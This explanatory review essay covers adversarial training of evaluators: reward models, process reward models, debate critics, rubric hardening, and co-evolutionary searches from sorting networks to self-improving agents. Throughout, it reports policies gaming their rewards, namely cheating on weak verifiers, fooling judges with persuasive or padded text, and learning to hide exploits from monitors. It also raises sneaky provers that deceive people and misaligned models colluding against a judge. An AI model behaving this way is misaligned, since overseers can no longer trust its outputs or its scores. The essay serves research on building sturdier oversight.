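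Beigi and colleagues argue that the Auditor can stay frozen because it has already faced an opponent trained to evade it. The coding result casts some doubt on this, because the policy still cheated nearly five times as often as before training. The range of exploits the Auditor could detect was also fairly narrow. An Auditor trained on sycophancy could detect padding, and one trained on padding could detect sycophancy, but when either the training or the test involved code, the AUC was only 0.55 to 0.62, where chance is 0.5. Penalising whatever a monitor can detect may also teach a policy to hide its exploits instead of abandoning them.

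### Checking against known solutions

Labels are easier to get when a correct solution already exists. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, used such solutions to train a *process reward model*, which judges each step of a solution as well as its final answer. Their generator takes one correct step from a worked mathematics solution and tries to rewrite it to be wrong but look right. The process reward model then marks the step as correct or incorrect.

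| Outcome | Generator's reward | Process reward model's reward |
|---|---|---|
| The step is wrong and passes as correct | +1 | −1 |
| The step is wrong and the model catches it | 0 | +1 |
| The step is still correct, and the model accepts it | −1 | +1 |
| The step is still correct, and the model rejects it | −1 | −1 |

A program determines whether the rewritten step is really wrong by comparing it with the original, using symbolic algebra, numerical tests, and checks of units and named quantities. It also requires the new step to resemble the original, so the generator cannot succeed by producing nonsense. Half of the process reward model's training data are correct steps, and the other half are errors from current and past generators.

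The generator made subtler errors as the run went on. In one probability problem, it first miscounted the faces of a die. Much later, it got every calculation right but used a plain average where the problem needed a weighted one.

Juneja and colleagues used the process reward model to guide four other language models through mathematics problems. They reported an average gain of 3.4 percentage points over the best earlier process reward model, but the individual benchmark scores they list give an average gain of about 2.3 points. When they used the model as a training reward, a 12-billion-parameter policy reached 86.8% on a standard mathematics test, compared with 80.0% for a reward based only on final answers.

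The researchers' two remedies for circling, optimistic updates and a bonus for variety, appear to matter in practice. One model's guided accuracy fell from 85.2% to 79.2% without the optimistic updates and to 80.9% without the bonus. The researchers also prove that their game converges at a steady rate under certain conditions. The proof covers the players' probabilities of choosing each action, and they do not claim that training finds the equilibrium in the networks' parameters.

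The process reward model still missed one recurring error, applying a theorem when its conditions aren't met. The checking program had a test for this, so a label was available. Juneja and colleagues suspect that their 8-billion-parameter generator was too weak to produce such errors. In a separate experiment, using a larger generator helped more than using a larger evaluator.

### Demonstrations as the standard

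Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, return to the original generator and discriminator, but add a verifier. In their method, VARL, the discriminator learns to tell the policy's outputs from demonstrations, which are mostly the work of people. The policy's reward is

reward = (1 if the verifier accepts the output, otherwise 0) × (discriminator's probability that the output is a demonstration)

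An output that fails the verifier gets no reward, however human it looks. The discriminator trains alongside the policy, so any pattern that becomes more common in the policy's outputs than in the demonstrations starts to lower the reward.

In a bug-fixing task, VARL raised accuracy from 50% to 65%, about the same as training on the verifier alone. The VARL policy still made small edits, as human programmers do, while the verifier-only policy tended to rewrite whole programs. In story writing, where a judge model served as the verifier, VARL raised the win rate against human stories from 2% to 22%. Training on the judge alone gave a slightly higher win rate, but more than half of the resulting stories had an ominous tone, compared with about 10% of human stories.

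The third task had a deliberately weak verifier that the policy could tamper with. VARL raised the policy's true accuracy from 20% to 60%, and the policy cheated on 1% of problems. Policies trained on the verifier alone cheated more than 96% of the time, even with a KL penalty. Another AI model, o4-mini, wrote the demonstrations, and about 10% of them contained cheating.

The formula for the best discriminator partly explains this result. Suppose 10% of the demonstrations cheat, and half of the policy's accepted outputs do. The discriminator should then give a cheating output 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or 0.17, and an honest one 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5), or 0.64, which is nearly four times as much. In the experiment, cheating rose around step 30 and then fell back. But if the policy cheats only 1% of the time, the formula gives a cheating output 0.91 and an honest one 0.48. A perfect discriminator would therefore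 push the policy back towards 10%, so in principle a method that rewards resemblance to examples can't be expected to improve on them. The measured rate stayed below 10%, perhaps because the real discriminator was imperfect.

A similar problem with length arises here. When Damani and colleagues had the discriminator read whole stories, it relied heavily on their length, and the length of the policy's stories swung widely during training. Showing the discriminator short descriptions of plot, style and tone instead made training steadier. They report that their engineering effort reduced the instability but did not remove it.

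### Leaving the verdict to a judge model

Many tasks have no worked solutions or suitable demonstrations, so developers use a judge model. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use one to strengthen a rubric before any training starts. Their system runs entirely on prompts and involves no training of its own.

1. An attacker writes an answer that should meet every criterion in the rubric but contains a serious defect, and names the defect.
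2. A verifier model checks that the answer really gets full marks. A separate quality judge checks that the defect is present and makes the answer substantially worse.
3. If both checks succeed, a repair model revises the rubric.
4. The system accepts the revision only if the bad answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewer finds that the other valid criteria are intact.
5. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after several rounds without an accepted revision.

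The finished rubrics ranked an average of 77.1% of answer pairs correctly across nine test sets, compared with 70.1% for rubrics from a single prompt and 74.0% for the best competing method. Most of the gain over a single prompt depended on the attacker writing a concrete bad answer. Accuracy was 71.7% when the attacker only described possible defects, and 72.8% when it wrote ordinary answers without deliberate defects. The rubrics hardly grew, so the gain came from better criteria rather than more criteria.

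In reinforcement learning, policies trained with these rubrics did best on 13 of 15 combinations of model and measure, though often by small margins. The rubrics improved mostly in the early rounds. As with Adv-RM, the lack of later progress could mean that few flaws remained or that the attacker failed to find them. This is especially hard to settle because one language model played the attacker, the quality judge and the repairer. The researchers warn that the quality judge's errors can pass into the rubric.

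Another approach uses the adversary throughout training, as a critic that presents arguments to the judge. In an important forerunner, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a small verifier to predict whether solutions were correct, a "helpful" prover to write correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and a "sneaky" prover to write wrong ones that fooled it. The verifier became harder to fool. People with limited time also became better at checking the helpful prover's solutions, but worse at checking the sneaky prover's. Training an adversary against a model can therefore make the adversary better at deceiving people.

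Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a policy at Google DeepMind on competition-style mathematics problems. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning in which an AI model supplies the feedback.) The policy wrote a solution as the solver, then argued as the critic that the solution was wrong. A weaker judge model read the solution and the critique and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. If six votes favoured the solver, the solver earned a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers knew the true answers but used them only to measure the results.

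The judge stays fixed during training, but its decisions depend on what the critic points out. Because the critic changes, the evaluator as a whole adapts to the solver.

Without a critic, the solver soon learned to win votes with persuasive text that had nothing to do with the mathematics. Its reward rose while its accuracy fell. Accuracy peaked at 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one and 77.3% when training used the true answers, so the critic closed 45% of the gap. With the critic, accuracy then stayed near its peak. This is more useful than the higher peak, because developers without true answers cannot tell when to stop training.

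The critic had to learn along with the solver. In preliminary tests, critics that did not train were no better than having no critic. Matches between earlier and later versions showed the critic improving over roughly the first 25% of the run and the solver over about the first 40%. After that, neither improved consistently, and there was no clear sign of cycling.

The critic also exploited the judge. In early experiments without a length limit, it wrote longer and longer criticisms, won almost every time, and accuracy collapsed. A limit of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but may also have kept the critic from explaining subtle errors. Even with the limit, critics used emphatic formatting and quibbled about the wording of problems. When Kenton and colleagues rewarded a critic for convincing the judge of the true verdict, it learned slowly. A critic trained only to classify solutions did well,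 so the difficulty was apparently in persuading the judge.

In a blog post on the same experiments, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest that strong optimisation will find flaws in any fixed source of reward unless something is added to prevent it. A critic can prevent this only if it is trying to win, and they note that two already misaligned models could collude to fool the judge. The critic also has to know something that the judge doesn't. *When does debate help a weak judge?* tested debate on code and logic problems, without any training. It reports that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, mostly by stopping the judge from accepting wrong answers.

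### What an opponent adds to fresh samples

Iterated RLHF already collects new labels on the policy's latest outputs. An opponent makes each label more informative because it searches for mistakes that random samples rarely include. If one answer in 10,000 exploits a flaw, a random sample of 1,000 answers has about a 90% chance of missing it.

Bukharin and colleagues measured part of this advantage. They trained a policy against each reward model for three times as long as it took to get the best results, then compared its answers with their attacker's. Annotators confirmed a mistake by the reward model in 18–24% of the overtrained policy's pairs and 79–100% of the attacker's. The same number of human checks would therefore find more than three times as many mistakes in the attacker's pairs.

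Finding more of the evaluator's mistakes is not always more useful, because the adversary may find them in outputs the policy would never produce. Adv-RM's attacker mostly produced strange text, while the policies that Beigi and colleagues tested exploited the reward model with fluent, agreeable answers. Fresh samples from the policy show which mistakes it is actually exploiting, so developers with enough resources have good reason to use both these samples and an adversary.

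Neither source can establish which outputs are actually bad. In the attack on the 340-billion-parameter reward model, annotators did not confirm Adv-RM's automatic labels for about one in five pairs. Adding those pairs to the training data would have trained an evaluator to mark down answers that people considered just as good or better. A stronger adversary would not fix this, because it would supply more outputs with labels from the same source.

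## Cycling, disengagement and forgetting in co-evolution

When Adv-RM's attacker stopped succeeding, it was unclear whether the reward model had become robust or the attacker had got stuck. Researchers in evolutionary computation, who breed programs and designs by a rough imitation of natural selection, have faced this kind of doubt since about 1990. In *co-evolution*, they breed two populations at once and score the members of each by their results against the other.

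### Sorting networks and their parasites

In *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, Hillis (1990) used co-evolution to design sorting networks. A sorting network is a fixed list of instructions such as "compare the numbers in positions 3 and 7, and swap them if they are in the wrong order". A good one sorts every possible input with few comparisons. The best published design for 16 numbers needed 65 comparisons in 1962 and 60 in 1969.

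Hillis first ran ordinary evolution on a population of 65,536 networks laid out on a grid. Each generation had three steps.

1. The program tests every network on a random sample of lists and scores it by the share it sorts correctly.
2. It discards the lower-scoring half.
3. Neighbouring survivors combine parts of their instructions, with occasional random changes (mutations), to form the next generation.

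The best network from these runs needed 65 comparisons. Runs tended to get stuck after a few hundred generations, because any small change to a decent network made it worse. The tests also stopped being useful early on, since almost every network passed most of them.

He then let the tests evolve too. Each "parasite" was a set of 10 to 20 lists at one point on the grid, and its score was the number of those lists that the network at the same point failed to sort. The network's score depended on the same lists. When many networks shared a flaw, lists that exposed it spread through the parasite population and lowered those networks' scores. These runs showed no sign of getting stuck even after tens of thousands of generations, and the best network needed 61 comparisons.

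Hillis reports that runs with parasites were consistently better and faster, but doesn't say how many runs he did. He also tried varying the tests over time and from place to place without evolving them, but gives no results for those versions. Some of the gain may therefore have come from the variety of the tests rather than from their evolving against the solutions.

### Four ways to fail

The simplest case of *cycling* is rock-paper-scissors. Cartlidge and Bullock (2004), in *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, evolved two populations of 20 players, each defined by its chances of playing rock, paper and scissors. The best strategy is to play each a third of the time, because no opponent can exploit it. But when one population leaned towards paper, the other moved to scissors, the first then moved to rock, and so on, with a full cycle taking about 40 generations. Every move was a sensible response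 to the current opponents, but neither population improved. The spiral in adversarial training is closely related.

*Disengagement* happens when one side beats the other every time. Suppose prey discover a hiding place that no predator can find. All the prey then score 100% and all the predators score zero, so selection can't favour a slightly better predator over a worse one. GRPO has the same weakness, because when every answer in a group fails, they all get an advantage of zero.

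In an evolving population the damage goes further than lost time. Cartlidge and Bullock, in *Caring versus Sharing* (2003), evolved two populations of 25 strings, each with 100 zeros or ones, in which the string with more ones won a contest. They gave one population an advantage by making 75% of its mutations produce a one, compared with 50% for the other. In a typical run the populations disengaged for about 250 generations. With no selection to oppose them, random mutations pulled the strings back to about 75 and 50 ones. The stronger side got worse while winning every contest. (A language model that receives no training signal mostly stays as it is, so this decay is less of a worry for a policy.)

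*Overspecialisation* means becoming good at beating particular opponents and little else. Cartlidge's doctoral thesis, *Rules of Engagement* (2004), gives the hypothetical example of tennis players evolved against opponents with slow reactions. The players hit the ball harder and harder but lose accuracy, agility and stamina, so an all-round player would beat them.

*Forgetting* can begin after a whole population has mastered a skill. Suppose every network learns to sort lists that arrive in reverse order. Tests made of reversed lists then score nothing and die out. Without them, a mutation that ruins this ability doesn't lower a network's score, so it can spread. Reversed lists would then work again as tests if any reappeared, which is one way that forgetting leads to cycling. Forgetting can happen in the same way with the evolving rubrics of Shao and colleagues.

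### Why scores against current opponents mislead

In Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, the Red Queen has to keep running to stay in the same place. In 1973 the biologist Leigh Van Valen used her as a metaphor for species that must keep adapting just to keep up with other species that are adapting too. The same situation makes progress hard to measure in a co-evolutionary search, because a score against current opponents compares two things that are both changing.

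The Bradley–Terry formula makes this easy to see, with the hidden strengths of two players in place of the scores of two answers.

| What happened | Player's strength | Opponent's strength | Player's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 50% |
| Both improved | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| Both got worse | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Only the opponent got worse | 2 | 0 | 88% |

A flat line can hide great progress or steady decline, and a rising line may mean only that the opposition has weakened. Cartlidge and Bullock call plots of such scores over time "effectively meaningless". Real contests can be worse than the table suggests, because the formula places everyone on a single scale of strength and so can't represent cycles like rock-paper-scissors. A developer who checks only that each new chat model beats the previous one has the same problem, since a series of versions could win every such comparison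 while going round in a circle.

### Telling progress from circling

In 1995 Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller, who were evolving simulated pursuers and evaders, proposed replaying history. Cartlidge and Bullock describe the procedure.

1. Save the best member of each population in every generation.
2. When the run is over, play each saved member of population A against the saved members of B from its own generation and every earlier one.
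3. Plot the results as a grid of grey squares, with darker squares for bigger wins by A.

Researchers call the result a CIAO plot, for "current individual versus ancestral opponent". Steady progress should give a smooth change of shade, because each individual beats distant ancestors more easily than recent ones. Regular cycling should give diagonal bands, because an individual beats opponents from a few generations back, loses to some older ones, and beats some that are even older.

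Of the 22 published plots that Cartlidge and Bullock found, eight showed progress, four showed no progress, and ten were "tartan", an irregular patchwork of lines and rectangles. None of the 22 had regular bands. Some researchers had interpreted the tartan pattern as evidence of cycling.

To test that reading, Cartlidge and Bullock returned to rock-paper-scissors with more complicated players, each a small network of states that determined its next move from the opponent's last one. Useful mutations were now harder to find, so a population might go many generations without countering its opponents and then change abruptly. The populations still cycled, at irregular intervals, and the plot showed a tartan pattern. The researchers then switched selection off, so that players reproduced at random regardless of their scores, and the plot showed a tartan pattern again.

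Recording particular events distinguished the two cases. With selection on, whenever B's best player turned to rock, A's best player later turned to paper, while under random drift the events followed no order. This kind of check works only if the researcher knows which events to look for, which is easy in rock-paper-scissors and hard in most other problems. Each of these studies also relies on one representative run, and the researchers compared the plots by eye.

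A full tournament between generations also pairs the early members of A with the later members of B, which fills in the other half of the grid. If early networks perform as well on late tests as late networks do, the networks have not improved. For a run of 256 generations, the full tournament raises the number of pairings from 32,896 to 65,536.

Replays of either kind use only opponents from the same run, so they can't reveal a weakness that none of those opponents exploited. Finding one requires an external test. Sorting networks have a perfect one, because a network that sorts every list of zeros and ones will sort any list. For 16 inputs there are 65,536 such lists, and a computer can try them all. Most problems have no such test. Cartlidge mentions a group that measured its evolved backgammon players against an existing program, PUBEVAL. A fixed opponent is informative only while some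 players beat it and others don't, and Cartlidge warns that designing a good set of tests may be as hard as solving the original problem.

The thesis compares co-evolution to school exams in England and Wales, where A-level pass rates had risen for 21 years in a row. The exams had changed along with the teaching, so the pass rates alone could not show whether pupils had improved. Cartlidge suggests giving a small sample of pupils the same exam every year and keeping it secret, because it would stop being an independent measure if teachers prepared pupils for it.

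### Remembering old opponents

The main remedy for forgetting and cycling is the *hall of fame*, which Christopher Rosin and Richard Belew developed in the 1990s while evolving players for games such as Nim. After each generation, the program copies the best member of each population into an archive. It then scores new individuals against samples of both current and archived opponents, so a player that has lost an old skill scores lower. Keeping all the preference data in iterated RLHF provides a similar memory.

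Cartlidge reports that the hall of fame improved results in several domains, but it takes a lot of computation and weakens the pressure that makes co-evolution useful. Suppose each individual plays 25 current opponents and everyone in the archive. By generation 500, current opponents account for only 5% of its contests. The search is then almost ordinary evolution against a fixed test, and can get stuck as Hillis's first runs did.

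Björn Olsson's variant keeps the archive small. It freezes one population while the other evolves, until a member of the evolving population beats every opponent in the frozen population and the archive. That member joins the archive, and the populations swap roles. This also gives the weaker side as many generations as it needs to catch up.

### Rewarding rare wins

Rosin and Belew's second remedy, *competitive fitness sharing*, protects variety. Each opponent is worth one point, which is split among all those that beat it. If nine networks out of ten can sort list A and only the tenth can sort list B, each of the nine gets a ninth of a point and the tenth gets a whole point. Ordinary scoring would score all ten equally, and the rare ability might disappear by chance.

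*Shared sampling* applies similar reasoning to the choice of opponents. If test 1 defeats networks P, Q and R, test 2 defeats P and Q, and test 3 defeats only S, then a sample of two should contain tests 1 and 3. Test 2 has more victories than test 3, but only against networks that test 1 also defeats. The program selects the sample using the previous generation's results, so a few contests can challenge every part of the population.

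Sharing has its own drawback, which Cartlidge and Bullock demonstrated with a matching game. Hosts had to match the parasites' strings, but a contest could be decided by either the ones or the zeros. With sharing, the hosts split into two groups, one good at ones and the other at zeros. Overall, the hosts won about half their contests, but each was helpless in the kind its group wasn't good at. Neither group was under pressure to change. Researchers call this *mediocre stability*, and it can't be distinguished by scores alone from an even contest between capable players.

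### Holding back the stronger side

Neither memory nor variety guarantees engagement, because even a very diverse population can lose every contest. Cartlidge and Bullock address this with *reduced virulence*, an idea they took from biology. A parasite that spreads through its host's contact with others, as the common cold does, benefits from keeping the host active.

Let x be a parasite's number of wins divided by the number that the best parasite achieved in that generation. The parasite's score is

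f(x) = 2x/λ − x²/λ²

where λ, between 0.5 and 1, sets the virulence. The score is highest when x equals λ.

| Share of the best parasite's wins (x) | λ = 1 | λ = 0.75 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| 0.75 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0 |

At λ = 1, more wins always give a parasite a higher score. At λ = 0.75, a parasite that wins as often as the best one scores below a parasite that occasionally loses. Those losses show which hosts are better, so the formula can prevent disengagement. But once disengagement is complete and every parasite wins every contest, x is 1 for all of them, so they all get the same score and the formula doesn't help.

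Cartlidge and Bullock, in *Learning lessons from the common cold* (2002), first tried a simpler version in which a parasite scored best when its hosts won 25% of their contests. In the harder of two tests, the parasites had a large advantage, with ones in 87.5% of a random parasite's positions and 50% of a random host's. Under ordinary scoring, the populations disengaged at once and never recovered. With this reduced virulence, they stayed engaged in every run, and both hosts and parasites ended up with more ones.

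The matching game allowed a direct comparison with sharing. These are the outcomes of typical runs.

| Parasite scoring | Without sharing | With sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (λ = 1) | Cycling, with spells of disengagement | Two groups of specialist hosts |
| Reduced virulence (λ = 0.5) | Generalist hosts | Specialists at first, then generalists |

At low virulence, populations can stay fully engaged but settle well short of the best solution, because their opponents are too weak to push them further. The right λ also changes during a run, and in 2003 Cartlidge and Bullock had no successful way to adjust it automatically. *Autonomous Virulence Adaptation Improves Coevolutionary Optimization* (2011) describes a method that learns to adjust λ, and reports that this method beat a fixed setting on sorting networks and maze navigation.

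### Programs that fight their predecessors

In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) studied these questions in searches that use language models. They used Core War, a 1984 game in which short programs called warriors share one computer memory and try to make each other crash. Warriors can overwrite any part of that memory, including their opponents' code and their own.

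The researchers first ran ordinary search against a fixed opponent, separately for each of 294 warriors written by people, with GPT-4.1 mini proposing changes to the code. For 96.3% of the human warriors, at least one evolved warrior could win or draw. But the evolved warriors were overspecialised, and the average one could win or draw against only 27.9% of the human warriors.

The full method, also called Digital Red Queen, works in rounds.

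1. Start with one warrior.
2. In each round, the language model repeatedly modifies warriors, and the system tests each result in a battle with the champions of earlier rounds.
3. The system sorts the candidates by how many parallel processes they start and how much memory they touch, and keeps the best of each kind. When the researchers removed this protection for variety, the search did worse.
4. The best warrior of the round joins the list of opponents. It never changes again.

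The score rewards survival and the elimination of rivals. In a battle among N warriors, the system gives out N points evenly over time and divides them among the warriors still running. If three warriors all last to the end, each gets one point. If two crash halfway through, the survivor gets two points.

Kumar and colleagues used *generality* as an outside measure. It is the share of 317 human-written warriors that a warrior beats or draws with one-on-one, and the search never optimised it. Average generality rose over the rounds across 96 runs from different starting warriors. One of the best warriors beat 80% of the human-written ones and drew with a further 4%.

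They also varied how many past champions each new warrior had to face. To measure cycling, they counted trios in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. Increasing the number of past champions from one to ten cut these trios by 77%.

Generality rose at every history length, even when warriors faced only the latest champion and cycles were common, so cycles don't rule out progress. But the short-history runs kept some memory, because every round's search started from a collection that included all the earlier champions. A skill that no current opponent had could still survive among the starting candidates. The experiment therefore measures the effect of forgetting old tests more than that of forgetting old solutions.

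The longer history has the same drawback as a hall of fame. With ten opponents in the arena, the newest has roughly a tenth of the influence, and each further addition changes the task less. Kumar and colleagues found that warriors' behaviour changed more slowly in later rounds, and say they partly expected this for that reason. A slowdown is therefore poor evidence that the search has found all there is to find. They put more weight on their finding that separate runs grew more alike in behaviour, though not in code. This effect was weak and appeared only when they combined many runs.

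### Setting the test and judging the answer

In all these experiments, something outside both populations determines which side wins. A list can be checked for order, and the Core War simulator records which programs are still running. Parasites make no judgements that could be wrong, so they only have to be difficult.

The analogy between evaluators and Hillis's parasites breaks down because an evaluator also judges whether results are correct. If the parasites had decided whether a list was sorted, the highest-scoring parasite would have been one that failed every network. Co-evolution supports changing the tests as the search moves, but it offers no way to keep the judgements correct.

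These remedies only partly carry over to evaluators. An archive of old lists remains valid because a list that exposed a faulty network in generation 10 is just as fair a test in generation 1,000, but an archive of old preference labels also preserves every mistake the raters made. Fitness sharing could help preserve a criterion that catches a rare fault, provided someone has checked that it is a fault.

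Reduced virulence makes sense for whatever chooses the problems, which could aim for ones the policy solves some of the time. It would do harm if applied to verdicts, because a verifier that accepted a quarter of the flawed proofs to keep scores varied would train the policy to write flawed proofs. When every proof in a batch is wrong, the verifier should reject them all, even though the policy learns nothing from it. Easier problems, or partial credit for sound steps, would restore the signal without a false verdict.

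## Replacing evaluators at intervals in self-improving agent searches

An *agent* here is a language model together with its prompts, its tools and the code that decides what it does next. In a self-improving search, agents edit the code around the model without changing the model's weights. The search tests the edited versions and keeps them in an archive, arranged as a family tree, so it can return to an old branch when a newer one stops improving.

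Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical proposal from 2003, would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove that the change was an improvement. Recent systems use test results instead of proofs. The Darwin Gödel Machine ranks agents by their scores on a fixed benchmark. The Huxley Gödel Machine also uses a fixed benchmark but chooses which agent to edit next by pooling each agent's results with its descendants' results, because an agent's own score poorly predicts how good its descendants will be.

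Agents may eventually pass nearly everything in a fixed benchmark, and some tasks, such as writing a scientific paper, have no benchmark. *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026), a University of Cambridge news article, reports researchers' view that a fixed test comes to limit how far an agent can improve. They propose letting the search improve its evaluators too.

### How the Red Queen Gödel Machine works

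*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, June 2026, later revised) describes a search in which each archive entry is a whole workspace. Each workspace contains agents that do a task (such as a paper writer), evaluators that judge such work (such as a paper reviewer), and a meta-agent that edits all of this code, including its own. The name comes from Van Valen's Red Queen metaphor.

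The search runs in periods called *epochs*.

1. The system freezes one evaluator for each kind of work that needs judging. This evaluator scores every agent until the epoch ends.
2. Meta-agents go on producing new workspaces, each with its own version of the evaluator. The system scores these challengers on an anchor, a fixed set of examples with trusted labels. For paper reviewers, the anchor is 100 papers with known accept or reject decisions.
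3. At the end of the epoch, the system compares the frozen evaluator with the challengers on the anchor. A challenger takes over only if it scores strictly higher.
4. After a replacement, the system erases every score that depended on the old evaluator. It keeps the agents, their outputs, and any scores that the old evaluator did not affect, such as results from running code.
5. The system re-scores an old agent only when the search returns to it, and it shows the new evaluator the agent's saved outputs instead of having the agent do the work again.

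The comparison in step 3 uses a cautious estimate, so a challenger can't easily win on a short lucky run. After S successes and F failures, the score is the 5th percentile of a Beta(1 + S, 1 + F) distribution, which shows how plausible each success rate is given those results. An evaluator that is right on 8 of 10 examples scores 0.53, and one that is right on 80 of 100 scores about 0.73.

Step 4 erases old verdicts so that they don't outweigh new ones. Suppose a lenient reviewer accepted 18 of a writer's first 20 papers, and a stricter replacement accepts 2 of the next 10. The pooled acceptance rate is 67%, although the current reviewer accepts only 20%. When Iacob and colleagues switched erasure off, the ranking of agents barely changed after a replacement (the rank correlation stayed at 0.90 or higher), so the new reviewer had little influence on the search.

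Re-scoring would take a lot of computation if evaluators changed often, so the system checks for replacements only when the number of evaluations has doubled since the last check. Even if every check re-scored everything, the extra work would be at most twice the number of evaluations in the search. With a check after every evaluation, it would grow with the square of that number.

### How much a replacement can lose

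Let Q(e) be evaluator e's exact score on the anchor. If the system could measure Q exactly, every replacement would raise it. In practice, it has only estimates. If each estimate is within η of the exact score, then

Q(new) ≥ Q(old) − 2η

Suppose η is 3 points. The current evaluator has a true score of 80 but an estimated score of 77, and a challenger has a true score of 75 but an estimated score of 78. The challenger replaces the current evaluator, and the true score drops by 5 points. A replacement can lower the true score by at most 6 points, because each of the two estimates can be off by at most 3.

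The bound limits the loss from one replacement to 2η, so after k replacements it guarantees only that the total loss is no more than 2kη. Losses can add up this way only if the estimates change between epochs. If every evaluator kept its first estimate, the winning estimate could never fall, and the total loss would stay within 2η however many replacements there were.

Estimates in this system change as results come in. In one coding run, the search replaced its code reviewer 11 times but used only 8 different reviewers, so some must have returned after being replaced. The criterion for choosing reviewers also changed during that run, which may explain some of the returns. With an η of 3 points, the guarantee would allow a loss of 66 points over 11 replacements. The reviewers' anchor score rose from 0.03 to 0.48, but part of the rise may reflect more results rather than better reviewing,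 because a cautious estimate goes up as evidence accumulates.

A more basic limit is that the guarantee covers only the anchor, not the outputs that the search now produces.

### The coding results

Iacob and colleagues compared their method with a version of the Huxley search that kept its evaluators frozen.

| Task | Measure | Fixed evaluator | Red Queen Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (long software tasks) | Held-out tasks passed | 75.0% | 82.1% |
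| Polyglot (coding exercises) | Held-out tasks passed | 69.9% | 71.7% |
| Scientific papers | Average acceptance by four AI reviewers | 21.8% | 40.5% |
| Olympiad proofs | Average grade from three AI graders, out of 7 | 3.73 | 4.33 |

The coding gains amount to only two or three tasks. On DeepSWE, the two coders passed 23 and 21 of the 28 held-out tasks. On Polyglot, they passed 119 and 116 of 166. The researchers ran each search once, so chance could easily account for either difference. On Polyglot, however, the new method also reached its best coder with fewer tokens.

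In both coding searches, agents could already run their code against tests, and the evolving reviewer provided an additional score. On DeepSWE, the researchers checked that score by comparing the reviewers' verdicts on code changes with the test results. Every reviewer except the last accepted nearly all changes, including 82–100% of those that failed their tests. The search produced the winning coder after only three replacements, while these lenient reviewers were still in use.

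The last reviewer was more accurate but very strict, accepting only 35% of passing changes and 21% of failing ones. On 337 changes that an earlier reviewer had also judged, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on passing and on failing changes) was 0.64, compared with 0.52 for its predecessors and 0.5 for guessing. The anchor examples used to promote it came from other models' attempts at the benchmark, so the improvement measured on them carried over only partly to the search's own output.

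Trying to improve the reviewers may have helped the search produce the winning coder, even though the reviewers' verdicts provided little useful information. Iacob and colleagues report that 83% of the accepted code edits in this run changed code that both the coder and the reviewer used. The winning line began with an edit that made the reviewer read the existing code before judging a change and gave the coder new instructions for working through a task's requirements.

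A separate experiment did repeat its searches, running five for each method. Agents wrote reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot to walk, and the researchers then asked the best agent from each search to write reward functions for jumping. One method used the same walking task throughout, while the other added an obstacle and then a larger one. All five searches with obstacles produced a robot that jumped, compared with three of the five without, and the average height reached was 19% greater. This supports changing the tests during a search, but it provides little evidence about replacing judges, because a fixed program did the scoring.

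### Who judged the papers and proofs

No human expert read the papers. Each writer produced 100, and four AI reviewers decided which to accept.

| Reviewer | Fixed-evaluator writer | Red Queen writer |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt from Sakana AI's paper-writing project | 1% | 5% |
| Reviewer from an earlier Darwin-style search | 12% | 40% |
| Reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search | 64% | 86% |
| Reviewer from the Red Queen search itself | 10% | 31% |
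| Average | 21.8% | 40.5% |

The last reviewer came from the same search as the winning writer, so it is not an independent judge. Without it, the averages are 25.7% and 43.7%, still a large gain. The winning writer used about five times as many search tokens as its rival, but extra computation is not the main explanation for the gain, because another writer from the same search averaged 38.8% with nearly the same amount of computation as the rival.

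The reviewers agree on which writer is better but disagree on whether its papers are good. One accepted 5% of them and another accepted 86%. The average acceptance rate of 40.5% therefore depends heavily on which reviewers are on the panel, and it is almost no help in estimating how many of the papers a real conference would accept.

The proof results are weaker. The evolved prover averaged 4.33, compared with 4.07 for a prover that people had designed for Olympiad problems. Without the evolved prover's own grader on the panel, the evolved prover averaged 4.03 and the human-designed one 4.08. The evolved prover also earned full marks less often, on 48.3% of gradings compared with 55.0%.

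This second measure matters because the search counted a proof as a success only if the frozen grader gave it full marks. That grader gave full marks to 60% of the evolved prover's proofs, while the two outside graders gave them to 40% and 45%. All three gave full marks to 55% of the human-designed prover's proofs. We would expect this pattern if the evolved prover had partly learned to exploit its grader. But there were only 20 problems, and the search's grader agreed with human grades more often than the other two did, so its marks may have been correct.

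Better evidence for replacing evaluators comes from runs in which Iacob and colleagues removed parts of the method. In a paper-writing run with a frozen reviewer, all 75 of the final writer's validation papers were accepted, so the reviewer's decisions no longer separated better papers from worse ones. With replacement, the search could still distinguish between writers. In the proof runs, the full method's prover averaged 3.60, compared with 3.05 for a control that used the same grader throughout while still evolving others. The full method's best grader matched human grades on 67.3% of proofs, and the control's best grader matched them on 65.7%. The uncertainty ranges overlap widely in both comparisons.

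### A pool of papers that earlier reviewers accepted

Reviewers can be too lenient with machine-written papers. The reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search accepted 45% of human-written test papers but 64–86% of the papers by evolved writers. An anchor set of human-written papers can't reveal this bias because it contains no machine-written ones.

Iacob and colleagues therefore added an adversarial pool. When a new reviewer takes over, the system collects the machine-written papers that the previous reviewer accepted. Challengers in the next epoch earn credit for rejecting them:

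score = ½ × accuracy on accepted human papers + ¼ × accuracy on rejected human papers + ¼ × share of the pool rejected

A reviewer that rejects everything scores 0.5, and so does one that accepts everything, so indiscriminate harshness brings no advantage.

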